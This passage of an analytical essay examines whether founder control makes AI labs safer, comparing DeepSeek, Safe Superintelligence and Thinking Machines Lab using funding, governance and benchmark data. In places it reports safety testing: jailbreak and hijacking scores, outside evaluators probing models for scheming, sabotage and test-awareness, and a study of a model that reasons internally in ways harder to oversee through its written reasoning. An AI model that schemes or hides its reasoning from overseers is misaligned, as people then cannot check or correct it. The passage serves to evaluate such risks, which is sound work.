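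Chinese regulation accounts for much of the political censorship. Rules in force since August 2023 make companies assess and register chatbots that they offer to the public in China, and keep forbidden political content out of the answers. But these rules apply to every Chinese lab, so they cannot explain why DeepSeek's safeguards are weaker than a domestic competitor's. Ubicloud, a cloud computing company, ran the same tests on several models:

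| Score out of 100 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 84.4 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 98.5 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 93.5 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Resisting hijacking | 59.0 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Protecting data | 62.2 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 80.5 |

Kimi and Nemotron both have open weights, so this is a fairly direct comparison. But it comes from a vendor's blog, and some of the test sets are tiny, with only 25 prompts for data protection. Concordia AI got results more favorable to DeepSeek, finding that with guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, including newer ones from Moonshot and Zhipu.

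Labs with ordinary investors have also sometimes documented their tests sooner than DeepSeek. Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 included results from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, when DeepSeek had published nothing similar for R1. In November 2026 Tencent, a listed company and DeepSeek's largest outside investor, had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release.

In June 2025 The Information reported that Liang had held back R1's planned successor because he was dissatisfied with its performance. An impatient investor might have demanded a release while R1 was still famous. The strengthening hypothesis relies on this freedom to delay, but Liang is not known to have used it to finish a safety test. One defense is that a lab eight months behind the frontier has less reason to hold back a model, since more capable ones are already on sale. That defense is weaker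 for open weights, because the developer cannot add filters or withdraw the model after release, as it could if it only sold access.

The spread hypothesis fits this record best. Liang said from the start that he wanted to do research and share it, and DeepSeek did both. He did not stress safety testing as an aim, and nobody else had the votes to make it one.

DeepSeek's safety record was better after it took outside money than in the years when it answered to no investors. It released the safer version of V4 Pro two months after the first round closed, and the commissioned assessment appeared while the company was preparing to list its shares. Investors may have asked for both, or Liang may have grown more worried as the models became more capable. Chinese developers in general were also turning to outside testers that autumn.

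## Safe Superintelligence: a founder who can refuse to release a product

Liang reportedly held back a DeepSeek model because its performance disappointed him, while Ilya Sutskever set up a lab that was supposed to be able to hold a model back for as long as safety required. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, an AI researcher. They planned to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and to sell nothing before it was ready.

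Safe Superintelligence's founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, promised that this business model would keep safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". No other lab has tried as openly to put into practice the hypothesis that founder control strengthens safety discipline.

### How the plan should work

A lab that sells nothing has no customers to lose and no launch dates to meet, and its researchers can use all of its computers. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that other labs use much of their computing power to serve customers and put much of their research effort into product features. He had experience of this at OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a fifth of its computing power to a team he co-led on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported a year later that the team had never received close to that amount.

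SSI's small staff helps its money last, although computers are the larger expense. The company had about 50 employees in July 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Safe Superintelligence Inc*. If each cost $2 million a year, the first $1 billion that SSI raised would pay them all for ten years.

Investors also have to accept a long wait. In September 2024 Gross told Reuters that SSI wanted backers who supported its mission and would let it spend a couple of years on research before bringing a product to market. Investors who took him literally would have expected to wait until the autumn of 2026. If they run out of patience, the founder's ability to refuse them depends on his voting control.

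The plan protects SSI only from "short-term" commercial pressure, which is a weakness because investors still expect a return eventually. Hetzner (2024) noted in Fortune that the founders had not explained how they would provide one, or whether they would cap profits as OpenAI had. Every investor's return depends on a single product, whereas a lab with other income could cancel one model and survive. The pressure to release may therefore be weak while SSI has little to release, and strongest once it has a very powerful system.

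The founders also promised to advance AI's capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so they committed to holding back sales of AI but not its development. Keeping a model in the lab prevents customers from misusing it, but somebody could still steal the model, or it could do damage through the lab's own computers.

### The money, and the offer from Meta

SSI has raised about $8 billion in three rounds, by the count in FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), a forecasting firm's analysis:

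| Date | Amount | Valuation | Investors | Approximate share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | NFDG, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel | 20% |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks and others | 6% |
| July 2026 | $5 billion (reported) | Not disclosed | Nvidia | 14% or less, unless the valuation fell |

According to Verdict, Bloomberg reported the $5 billion figure, which Nvidia did not disclose. Other published totals are slightly lower. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts the total at more than $7 billion and names Alphabet, Google's parent company, among the backers. NFDG, one of the first investors, was a fund that Gross ran with a partner.

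SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months, although the company had no product. *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's new AI startup* (Nolan, 2025) described the second round in February 2025, as it was coming together, when the valuation was already heading for more than $30 billion. Investors were paying for Sutskever's reputation, so he was in a strong position to set terms. There is no public information on whether he used that position to secure votes.

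Meta tested Sutskever's independence within weeks by offering to buy SSI while it was raising money at the $32 billion valuation. Sutskever told Patel that he refused, but that Gross, then SSI's chief executive, "in some sense said yes" and went to work for Meta. In a message to staff and investors, published in Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever announced that Gross had left on June 29, that he was taking over as chief executive himself, and that SSI would see its work through. He told Patel that nobody else had followed Gross to Meta.

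The refusal shows that Sutskever would turn down a lot of money to keep control of the project. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a founder who expected SSI to be worth more later would also have refused.

### Sutskever reconsiders

The founders called their plan a "straight shot" because SSI would build superintelligence without first selling weaker models. Sutskever answered "Maybe" when Patel asked him in November 2025 whether that was still the plan.

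He still saw merit in it, because companies in the market have to join a race that forces difficult trade-offs. But he said he might change course, both because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because there was value in letting the world see the most powerful AI. He argued that people find it hard to imagine systems that don't exist yet, and that reading an essay about a powerful AI is very different from watching one work. He expected governments, the public and the labs themselves to take safety more seriously once they had seen such systems. Over the previous year he had come to think that releasing AI in steps and in advance mattered more, and he said, with some hedging, that this might affect SSI's plans.

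In favor of early release, Patel also argued that airplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and he saw no reason why AI would be different. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would include a gradual release, and that the choice was about what to release first.

If Patel is right, a founder who refuses to release anything may be giving up one of the best ways to find faults. Patel's examples apply best to failures that people can notice and survive, and less well to a model whose first serious failure is a catastrophe. For early release to work, the early models must also be weak enough to learn from safely. A lab that works in secret for years and then releases a very capable first model loses the chance to learn from weaker ones in use, even if it admits users slowly.

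Sutskever also had a different kind of product in mind. He described a superintelligence as like a very bright student who learns each job by doing it, so deployment would involve a period of trial and error. The company would have to decide repeatedly whether to release such a system, because the model working a month later would not be the one testers had approved.

### Nvidia's investment and the launch that never came

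On July 27, 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a long-term partnership with it. Nvidia made the deal after getting rare access to SSI's research. SSI would use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform, and increase its computing power tenfold. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes SSI's post, which gave a deadline of 12 months and said its research was now worth scaling up.

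Eight months earlier, Sutskever had told Patel that SSI had enough computing power to prove its ideas. The two statements are compatible, because he had also said that building the best possible system takes much more. But they mark a change in the company's work, from testing ideas with 50 people to training a large model, which is more expensive.

A month later, on August 26, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product, the kind of pressure SSI had been built to avoid. One of them, Gavin Baker of the fund Atreides, had said publicly that SSI intended to launch its first language model, and Globes said this would happen by early the next week. The article gave no source for the claim about pressure and mixed it with speculation about what the model could do, such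 as update itself while reading. Globes also doubted that SSI had succeeded in making a safer AI.

As of November 14, Safe Superintelligence had released no model, product, research paper or public demonstration in 29 months, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). It had still released nothing by early December.

SSI never confirmed that it had planned a launch. Baker may have been wrong, or the company may have changed its schedule. If Sutskever did postpone a launch that an investor had just announced, it would be the first known case of him using his freedom to wait.

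### What SSI has not disclosed

Sutskever's share of the votes is unknown, but the funding rounds allow a rough estimate of how much stock outsiders own. If outside investors bought only new shares, and Nvidia paid at least the April 2025 price, these investors hold about 35% of SSI or less. Founders and employees would then own around two-thirds, enough to outvote the investors if every share has one vote. But that two-thirds would be split among Sutskever, Levy, the staff and perhaps Gross, who may have kept some of his stock.

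Investors also often negotiate a veto over particular decisions, whatever their share of the votes. Press reports revealed Murati's unusual powers at Thinking Machines Lab, but nobody has reported comparable terms for Sutskever. His refusal of Meta's offer is the best evidence that he can say no, although the other shareholders may have agreed with him.

SSI's safety rules are just as obscure. It has no known frontier safety framework. Its founding statement does not explain how the company would measure whether safety was "ahead", which results would stop a training run, or who could stop one besides Sutskever, to whom the technical team reports.

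A lab that has little revenue and releases nothing can work on very capable systems with few legal duties to tell the public about them. SSI has no revenue, so it falls outside the strictest parts of California's SB 53, and both SB 53 and the EU's code require model reports only at release.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

Sutskever had already taken part in one attempt to remove the head of an AI lab. In November 2023 he was one of six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, with Altman, Brockman and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI's investors had no vote on who ran it. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them but giving no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

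The decision lasted five days. By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. The threat was serious because Microsoft ran the computers OpenAI depended on and had rights to use its technology. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back.

Many of the staff were loyal to Altman and angry that nobody had explained the dismissal. They also had money at stake, because Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' holdings at a valuation of $86 billion, and those holdings would have lost most of their value if the company had collapsed. Thrive, Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return.

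Sutskever signed the employees' letter and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The directors could legally have refused to give in. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives during the crisis that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But the directors' legal power covered only the organization, and its people and computers could go somewhere else. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the directors would have governed an almost empty company while the same people continued the same work outside the nonprofit's control.

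The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the crisis for OpenAI's new board, concluded in 2024 that a breakdown of trust caused it, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. People often remember it as a fight over safety, and Globes, for example, describes an ideological dispute in which Sutskever wanted to limit the models. Sutskever's sworn testimony in 2025 mostly supports WilmerHale's conclusion. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. The crisis is therefore good evidence of how fragile a board's authority can be, but it does not show how staff would react if directors stopped a dangerous model and explained why.

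SSI also suggests an advantage of founder control. At OpenAI, directors whom most employees hardly knew overruled the leader whom the employees wanted to follow. At SSI, the leader himself would be the one to refuse a release, and everyone who joined knew that he might, so employees would probably accept a delay more readily. But for the same reason, they might not resist if he decided to release too early.

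### Five things a cautious lab needs

The two cases suggest that a lab can hold back alone only if its leader has enough votes, money, loyal staff and computing power, and keeps wanting to hold back:

| Condition | OpenAI's board, November 2023 | SSI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Yes; full legal power | Unknown for Sutskever alone |
| Money that lasts | No; it relied on Microsoft | Yes for now, but with no revenue |
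| Staff who stay | No; about nine in ten threatened to leave | Mostly; one co-founder left |
| A compute supplier who accepts delay | No; Microsoft offered to hire the staff | Unknown; the terms are secret |
| A decision-maker who keeps the same view | No; Sutskever reversed himself within three days | Partly; he now favors earlier release |

Money is probably the first condition that SSI will fail to meet. Sutskever told Patel that an AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. SSI's $8 billion would provide $1.6 billion a year for five years or $400 million a year for twenty. Anthropic rents 325,000 chips from SpaceX under one contract, at about $46,000 a year per chip. At that price, SSI could rent about 35,000 chips for five years or 9,000 for twenty, with nothing left for salaries. Computing power will get cheaper, but SSI has already spent some of the money.

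Patel also cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. At that rate, all the money SSI has raised would last about a year and a half. Sutskever answered that other labs spread their computers over many projects and SSI does not. That may be true, but the tenfold expansion still shortens the time before SSI needs another large sum. SSI might then have to turn to investors who expect products, as OpenAI did after Musk stopped funding it.

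SSI kept its staff through the summer of 2025, when Meta was hiring AI researchers aggressively. A group of 50 is easier to keep together than one of 770, and SSI's staff had chosen a lab without products. A rival could also hire all 50 more easily. That possibility reassures SSI's investors, as it reassured Murati's, but it endangers SSI because a buyer who wanted Sutskever's ideas without his caution could try to hire the people around him.

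Nvidia is a more promising partner for SSI than Microsoft was for OpenAI in two respects. It earns money when a lab buys chips, whether or not the lab sells anything, and it has no competing chatbot to which it could move SSI's staff. Globes expected SSI to repay Nvidia's investment by buying its graphics processors. Google also agreed in April 2025 to supply SSI with chips, according to Wikipedia, but it sells competing models, and its parent company owns part of SSI. Neither supplier has publicly promised to keep supplying a lab that delays its product indefinitely, and Nvidia's stake will pay off only if SSI becomes more valuable.

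Sutskever's changes of mind are harder to judge. He reversed himself in 2023 under extreme pressure, when the company he had helped build seemed about to fall apart. He changed his position on early release in calm conditions and gave safety reasons for it. A founder who could never revise a plan would also be dangerous. But investors who wanted a product by 2026 would have welcomed his new position on release, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether he changed his principles or gave in to pressure.

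### Can a secret lab be trusted?

SSI asks people to believe that it is careful, but outsiders cannot check whether it tests its models well or even has any models worth testing. Secrecy protects its ideas from competitors, which is a safety benefit if those ideas are dangerous, but it hides mistakes equally well.

SSI can keep its research secret and still let outsiders inspect it. It let Nvidia examine the research before the investment, although FutureSearch points out that Nvidia's praise is a business partner's endorsement, not an independent assessment. SSI could give the same access to an evaluator with no stake in the company, who could publish a judgment on its safeguards without revealing how the models work. It could also publish its safety research and keep the rest private, a possibility Sutskever has left open, according to FutureSearch. As of December 2026, SSI had done neither.

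### What waiting achieves while others continue

A lab that holds back alone cannot stop its competitors, so the benefit of waiting depends on how far ahead it is. Waiting delays public access to a dangerous capability by the length of the wait or the lab's lead, whichever is shorter. If a lab is two months ahead and waits a year, the public gets the capability only two months later. A lab with no lead doesn't delay the capability at all, but waiting still protects the public from any faults specific to its own model.

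Sutskever gave a reason why waiting might gain more than this. He told Patel that when one lab releases a new kind of AI, others may not know how it works, but they learn that something different is possible and start looking for it. If SSI really has a method nobody else is pursuing, it could delay competitors as well as itself by keeping quiet. Leaks reduce this benefit, and competitors already know roughly where to look from Baker's remarks and the rumors that followed.

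Agreements between labs would do more than one founder's refusal to release a product. Sutskever told Patel that capping the power of the strongest systems would help, perhaps through an agreement, but that he did not know how to do it. A year later Altman and Brockman, by then his competitors, made a similar proposal that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A founder with firm control could sign such an agreement quickly and keep to it over investors' objections, but could not make other labs sign.

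### If the founder changes or leaves

A safeguard that consists of one person's judgment ends when that person leaves, sells or changes their mind. SSI's first chief executive, Gross, left for a competitor after about a year. Sutskever replaced him easily because he already led the research, but Sutskever would be harder to replace, and SSI has announced no succession plan for him.

Ordinary labs also lose cautious leaders, as OpenAI did when Sutskever left. But a controlling founder can give up some power on lasting terms, which an ordinary chief executive usually cannot do. Sutskever could write a test for release into SSI's charter, or let an independent body veto a launch he wanted. This would limit his own freedom to release products, but it would also bind his successors. No such arrangement at SSI is public.

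### Having nothing to sell

SSI's silence could mean that the lab is careful or that it has not yet built anything impressive. It did give up revenue by not selling a moderately good model in the meantime. But its investors had agreed to this from the start, so for most of SSI's history Sutskever did not have to overrule anyone in order to wait.

Labs without a controlling founder have withheld models that were ready. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce disinformation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one nine months later. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic chose not to release a working version of its chatbot, Claude, partly because it did not want to speed up a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the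 following March. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive more recently listed steps the company had taken alone while calling for legislation to pace AI development.

These cases show that unilateral caution does not require founder control, though the restraint was fairly brief. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first by holding back in 2022, and it entered the market after a competitor had. SSI's supporters can argue that a founder with control could hold out for years despite repeated complaints from investors, and that he has to secure that control before there is anything to withhold.

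SSI has not yet publicly turned down eager customers or investors for the sake of safety, though it may have come close in August 2026. If Baker was right that SSI was planning a launch, somebody called it off, and SSI has not explained whether the model was unsafe, disappointing or unfinished.

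## Thinking Machines Lab: strong founder control with published safety documents

Mira Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, ten months after serving briefly as its interim chief executive during the board crisis, and announced Thinking Machines Lab the following February. Unlike SSI, Thinking Machines has released models, four of them between July and November 2026, each with a model card. If detailed press reports about Murati's voting power are right, she cannot lose a vote on her own board, so her lab is a useful test of whether a founder with that much power neglects safety documents.

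### A board vote that always wins

In the spring of 2025 Murati was close to raising $2 billion from investors led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Information reported, citing documents given to potential investors, that she would have one more board vote than all the other directors combined.

The other directors have one vote each, and Murati has one more vote than all of them combined. With four others she has 5 of 9 votes (55.6%), and with 15 others she has 16 of 31 (51.6%). She keeps a majority however large the board becomes, whereas Musk's share of the votes under his 2017 plan for OpenAI would have shrunk as the board grew.

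Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures told Garfinkle that investors tend to collect board seats with each funding round, until their directors outnumber everyone else's. Murati's weighted vote solves this problem by making the number of seats irrelevant. Garfinkle added that Murati may be able to abstain, which would leave a decision to the other directors.

A weighted board vote protects a founder only while she is a director, and shareholders can usually remove directors, so the founding team's shares also matter. These reportedly carry 100 votes each, which would let the team outvote all other shareholders with just under 1% of the stock. If the team owned 40% of the company, it would still have a majority of the votes after Thinking Machines sold a ninth of itself to new investors 31 times in a row.

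That majority belongs to the founding team, and the size of Murati's holding is not public. To control the shareholder vote, she would need about half of the 100-vote shares or a promise from colleagues to vote with her. At least three co-founders now work for competitors. If they kept their 100-vote shares, employees of Meta and OpenAI may be able to vote on who sits on Murati's board. If the shares instead lost their extra votes when the holders left, as some company charters provide, the departures strengthened her position.

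All of this comes from press reports about a deal that had not yet closed. Thinking Machines declined to comment on the terms, and it is unclear whether later investors changed them.

### What investors said for and against the terms

In 25 years of investing, Sands had seen such an arrangement only once before, in a deal a few weeks earlier. He thought Murati could get it because of her record and the size of the possible rewards in AI. Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings pointed out that such provisions sometimes only formalize the control a founder already has. OpenAI's directors, for example, fired Altman in 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days.

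Nnamdi Okike objected that the terms remove the board's core function. He gave the sale of the company as an example of a decision other directors could no longer influence. Selling a lab can matter as much for safety as releasing a model. Murati could refuse a careless buyer her investors liked, or accept one they distrusted. But the investors Garfinkle quoted were debating who should protect their money, and none of them discussed safety.

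### Pressures that votes cannot remove

Murati still needed large amounts of money, despite her voting power. In March 2026 Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that Nvidia had made a "significant investment" and that the lab would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, starting early in 2027. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs $50 billion or more. The lab can spread that cost over years by renting, but the $2 billion it raised in 2025 would cover only a small part of it.

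Thinking Machines Lab took time to raise more money. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Murati was discussing a round at a valuation of about $50 billion. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元* says those talks broke down, but software wrote that news item, so the claim needs better support. It is consistent with the lower valuation that investors discussed in September 2026, when The Information reported that Accel, an existing investor, might lead the round.

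DoNews reported that the lab opened the round on November 5, seeking $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion before the new money. The round does not appear to have closed by early December.

On those terms the new investors would own a ninth of the company. If Nvidia supplied half of the money, its new shares would make up about 5.6% of the stock but carry only about 0.14% of the votes, assuming the founding team still owned 40%. Nvidia's influence comes instead from its money and chips.

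Murati also could not keep her colleagues from leaving. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. By November a third of the team had left, according to Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. No public evidence suggests that disagreements over safety caused these departures.

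The departures weaken Don Butler's argument that investors could accept Murati's terms because a large company would pay to hire her team. Meta and OpenAI hired members of the team one by one and owed the investors nothing. Even so, the lab's valuation more than tripled in a year, so investors must have been paying for more than the original team.

### What the lab disclosed about Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling, its first model, on July 15, 2026, with open weights and a model card. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the company tested the model before release for flattery, manipulation, emotional dependency, encouragement of delusions, deception, sabotage, hacking, and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also tested versions with their refusals suppressed, to estimate what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards.

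The card includes scores on two public tests. FORTRESS pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones that look similar, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything. StrongREJECT is the jailbreak test that SpaceXAI also ran on Grok. Higher is better in each column, and the row for Inkling-Small comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026):

| Model | FORTRESS, dangerous requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests | StrongREJECT |
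|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

These models score about the same on StrongREJECT, but their scores on FORTRESS differ more. On FORTRESS, Inkling had the best score on dangerous requests of the six open-weight models in its card, and it answered nearly all the harmless ones. Claude Fable 5 was much harder to misuse but did badly on almost half of the harmless requests. The company's own table includes the unflattering result that Inkling-Small fell short on dangerous requests about 29% more often than Inkling. Inkling-Small did better than Inkling on several coding and science tests.

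For weapons, hacking and loss of control, the card gives conclusions without scores, so readers cannot check them. Thinking Machines found Inkling "materially below frontier capabilities" in its ability to deceive and sabotage, and concluded that the model gave no material help beyond what existing open-weight models offered. Even xAI's late card for Grok 4 included a score on a virology test.

California law probably did not require Thinking Machines to publish a safety report on Inkling. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each fragment of data. Inkling uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters at a time, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives the model's initial training data as 45 trillion fragments of text, images, audio and video. That comes to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, a ninth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Later training adds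 to the total but is unlikely to have raised it ninefold. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so the company may have owed a report to the EU's AI Office, but not a public model card.

The EU requires a public summary of a model's training data. Thinking Machines Lab dated its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) July 15, the day it put Inkling on the European market. In *Inkling* (2026), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison found almost nothing of interest in the company's documentation of its training data, and thought the model card much shorter than those he had come to expect from American labs. AIAL's *Inkling* (2026), an outside evaluation of the summary, rated its form more favorably, giving the document itself 87 out of 100 for transparency but the section with general information only 46 for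 clarity.

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, in Inkling's final training phase. The card mentions synthetic data but does not name Kimi as a source. This omission matters for safety because a model can pick up habits from another model's output, and Kimi K2.5 scored only 54.1% on the dangerous requests in FORTRESS. Inkling's own score suggests that it did not inherit much of this weakness.

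### Opening the weights in stages

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), an essay published on July 31, calls release "irreversible" because nobody can recall downloaded weights, and says that releasing weights indiscriminately would not be safe. It proposes asking before each release whether the model is safe and whether the people who would have to defend against its misuse are ready.

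A lab that is unsure of the answers can widen access step by step. It might first let customers use the model through a service it monitors, then let them fine-tune the model on the lab's computers, and publish the weights last. At each step the company would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". OpenAI also released GPT-2 in stages while Murati worked there.

The essay also names the four outside organizations that tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, including children. FAR.AI tried to get the model to help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected that it was being tested. Thinking Machines also ran its own tests, including a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the model could do. But the company published the essay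 16 days after releasing Inkling's weights and a day after releasing Inkling-Small's, too late to act on any objection.

Comparing a new model with existing open-weight models is a reasonable way to measure the harm one release adds. A bad actor gains little from Inkling if DeepSeek's model is equally capable and easier to misuse. But the standard loosens whenever a less careful lab releases something more dangerous, because every other lab can then match it without adding risk. Thinking Machines partly recognized this problem, writing that staying behind the most dangerous models was "important but not sufficient" and that it had also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

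The company advised developers to put filters around Inkling, because the model sometimes complied with harmful requests phrased as role-play or indirect questions. Filters protect the users of a well-run product but, as with DeepSeek's guardrails, they don't stop someone who leaves them off. In August, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 each to study such problems, and acknowledged that built-in safeguards may not survive later fine-tuning. The grants are credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, so they cost the company less than cash and bring it users. Still, researchers need fine-tuning access to find out whether a dangerous ability is missing from a model or only hidden.

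The lab's practice has varied from one model to the next:

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Model card | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | July 15 | July 15 | July 15 |
| Inkling-Small | July 30, after a preview on July 15 | July 30 | July 30 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | By November 7 | Planned for the following week; release unconfirmed |
| Inkling 2 Mini | November 20 | Linked at launch | November 20 |

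Inkling 2 Small was the first model that Thinking Machines Lab launched with closed weights. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) says that the company intended to publish the weights after outside safety testing had finished. Until then, customers could use and fine-tune the model only on Tinker. In *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저*, 박 (2026) explained that this interim stage lets customers train the model on their own data while the company can still monitor how they use it and withdraw access.

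The plan had safety weaknesses. Customers had the model before outside testers had finished, and users of the coding tool OpenCode had already tried early versions under the name Fledge-Alpha. The company also announced that it would release the weights the next week, which left little time to deal with any serious finding. While the weights were closed, anyone who wanted the model had to use Tinker, so the safer choice of keeping them closed also benefited the business.

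Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a small model that runs on a laptop, with a study of a risk in the model's design. The model runs its middle layers three times for every word fragment, which lets it reason longer without writing the reasoning down and makes it harder for people to oversee by reading its written reasoning. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) reports experiments on a research version. Going from one pass to three raised the length of task this version could do without written reasoning from 16 seconds to 37. Its written reasoning grew shorter but stayed readable, and it showed no trend toward more sabotage. Few customers would have asked for this study, so it is better evidence of a real interest in safety than a standard model card.

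### Murati's call for more checks

*Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that Murati used her first major public appearance in 18 months, in June 2026, to argue that the AI industry has too few structural checks. Under the reported terms, her own company has fewer internal checks than almost any other lab, and the other directors could not stop her from publishing weights even if they all thought them dangerous.

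The best reply, drawn from the strengthening hypothesis, is that a startup's board mostly checks the founder on behalf of investors, who may press for an early release. Protection for the public would then have to come from laws, independent testers and researchers who can examine the models. Murati's lab has given four outside groups early access, and its open weights let anyone study what it built. SSI offers outsiders neither. Murati's company argues that without strong open models, a few labs would hold most of the expertise, and everyone else would be less able to govern the technology.

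This reply justifies keeping investors from forcing a release, but not giving Murati the power to force one herself. Outside testers can advise her but are not known to have a veto, and researchers who download the weights can find a danger only after the model is public. She could fix much of this without giving investors control. If she can choose not to vote, she could promise to abstain whenever outside testers object to a release and let directors with no financial stake decide, but no such promise is public.

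### How much the case proves

Murati's record is evidence against a strong form of the weakening hypothesis. She and Musk both appear able to overrule everyone else at their companies, yet her lab published its first model card on launch day and his did not. So voting control alone does not lead to missing documents. The contrast fits the spread hypothesis better, although the two labs also sell different things. Thinking Machines sells customization to developers, who need to know a model's weaknesses before they build on it.

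Her record is much weaker evidence on whether control strengthens safety. The company said Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. Inkling solved 77.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, compared with 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. On a November test of making programs run faster on graphics chips, Inkling 2 Small averaged 54 of 69 tasks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 63. A lab in that position loses little by waiting a week or two, because customers who want the most capable model are already buying it elsewhere. Murati is not known to have held back a model that her investors wanted released.

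Thinking Machines may face a harder decision about releasing weights after the Vera Rubin systems arrive in 2027. If it uses them to train a frontier model, it could no longer argue that equally dangerous weights were already public. Withholding the new model's weights would break with the openness that the company has made part of its mission, and Murati could decide on her own to publish them.

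## What research on founder-led and controlled companies shows

There are too few AI labs to determine whether founder control affects safety, but economists have compared thousands of other companies by who owns and runs them. Most of these studies are financial, examining how boldly controlling owners invest and whether they waste other shareholders' money. A smaller group measures harm to workers and nearby residents, which is closer to what matters for AI safety.

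Even strong evidence that founders take more financial risk, or less, would not show how careful they are with other people's lives, because risk to the owner and risk to outsiders can move in opposite directions. A company that sells a proven but toxic product may earn steady profits while it endangers its neighbors, and a drug company that spends years on careful trials may lose its whole investment while endangering few people.

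### Founders and financial risk

An owner whose whole fortune is in one company has a strong reason not to gamble with it. *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Faccio, Marchica and Mura, 2011) tested this on 46,691 European companies between 1999 and 2007. The largest shareholder held 64% of the votes on average, and so could usually decide how much risk the company took. The paper counted how many companies each of these shareholders had invested in, and measured how much each company's profits varied over five years compared with others in its country and industry.

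Companies with better-diversified owners took more risk. Profits were 7.5% more variable at companies whose owners were at the 75th percentile of diversification than at those whose owners were at the 25th. That is a modest difference, like a company's return on assets typically varying by about 5.4 percentage points instead of 5.

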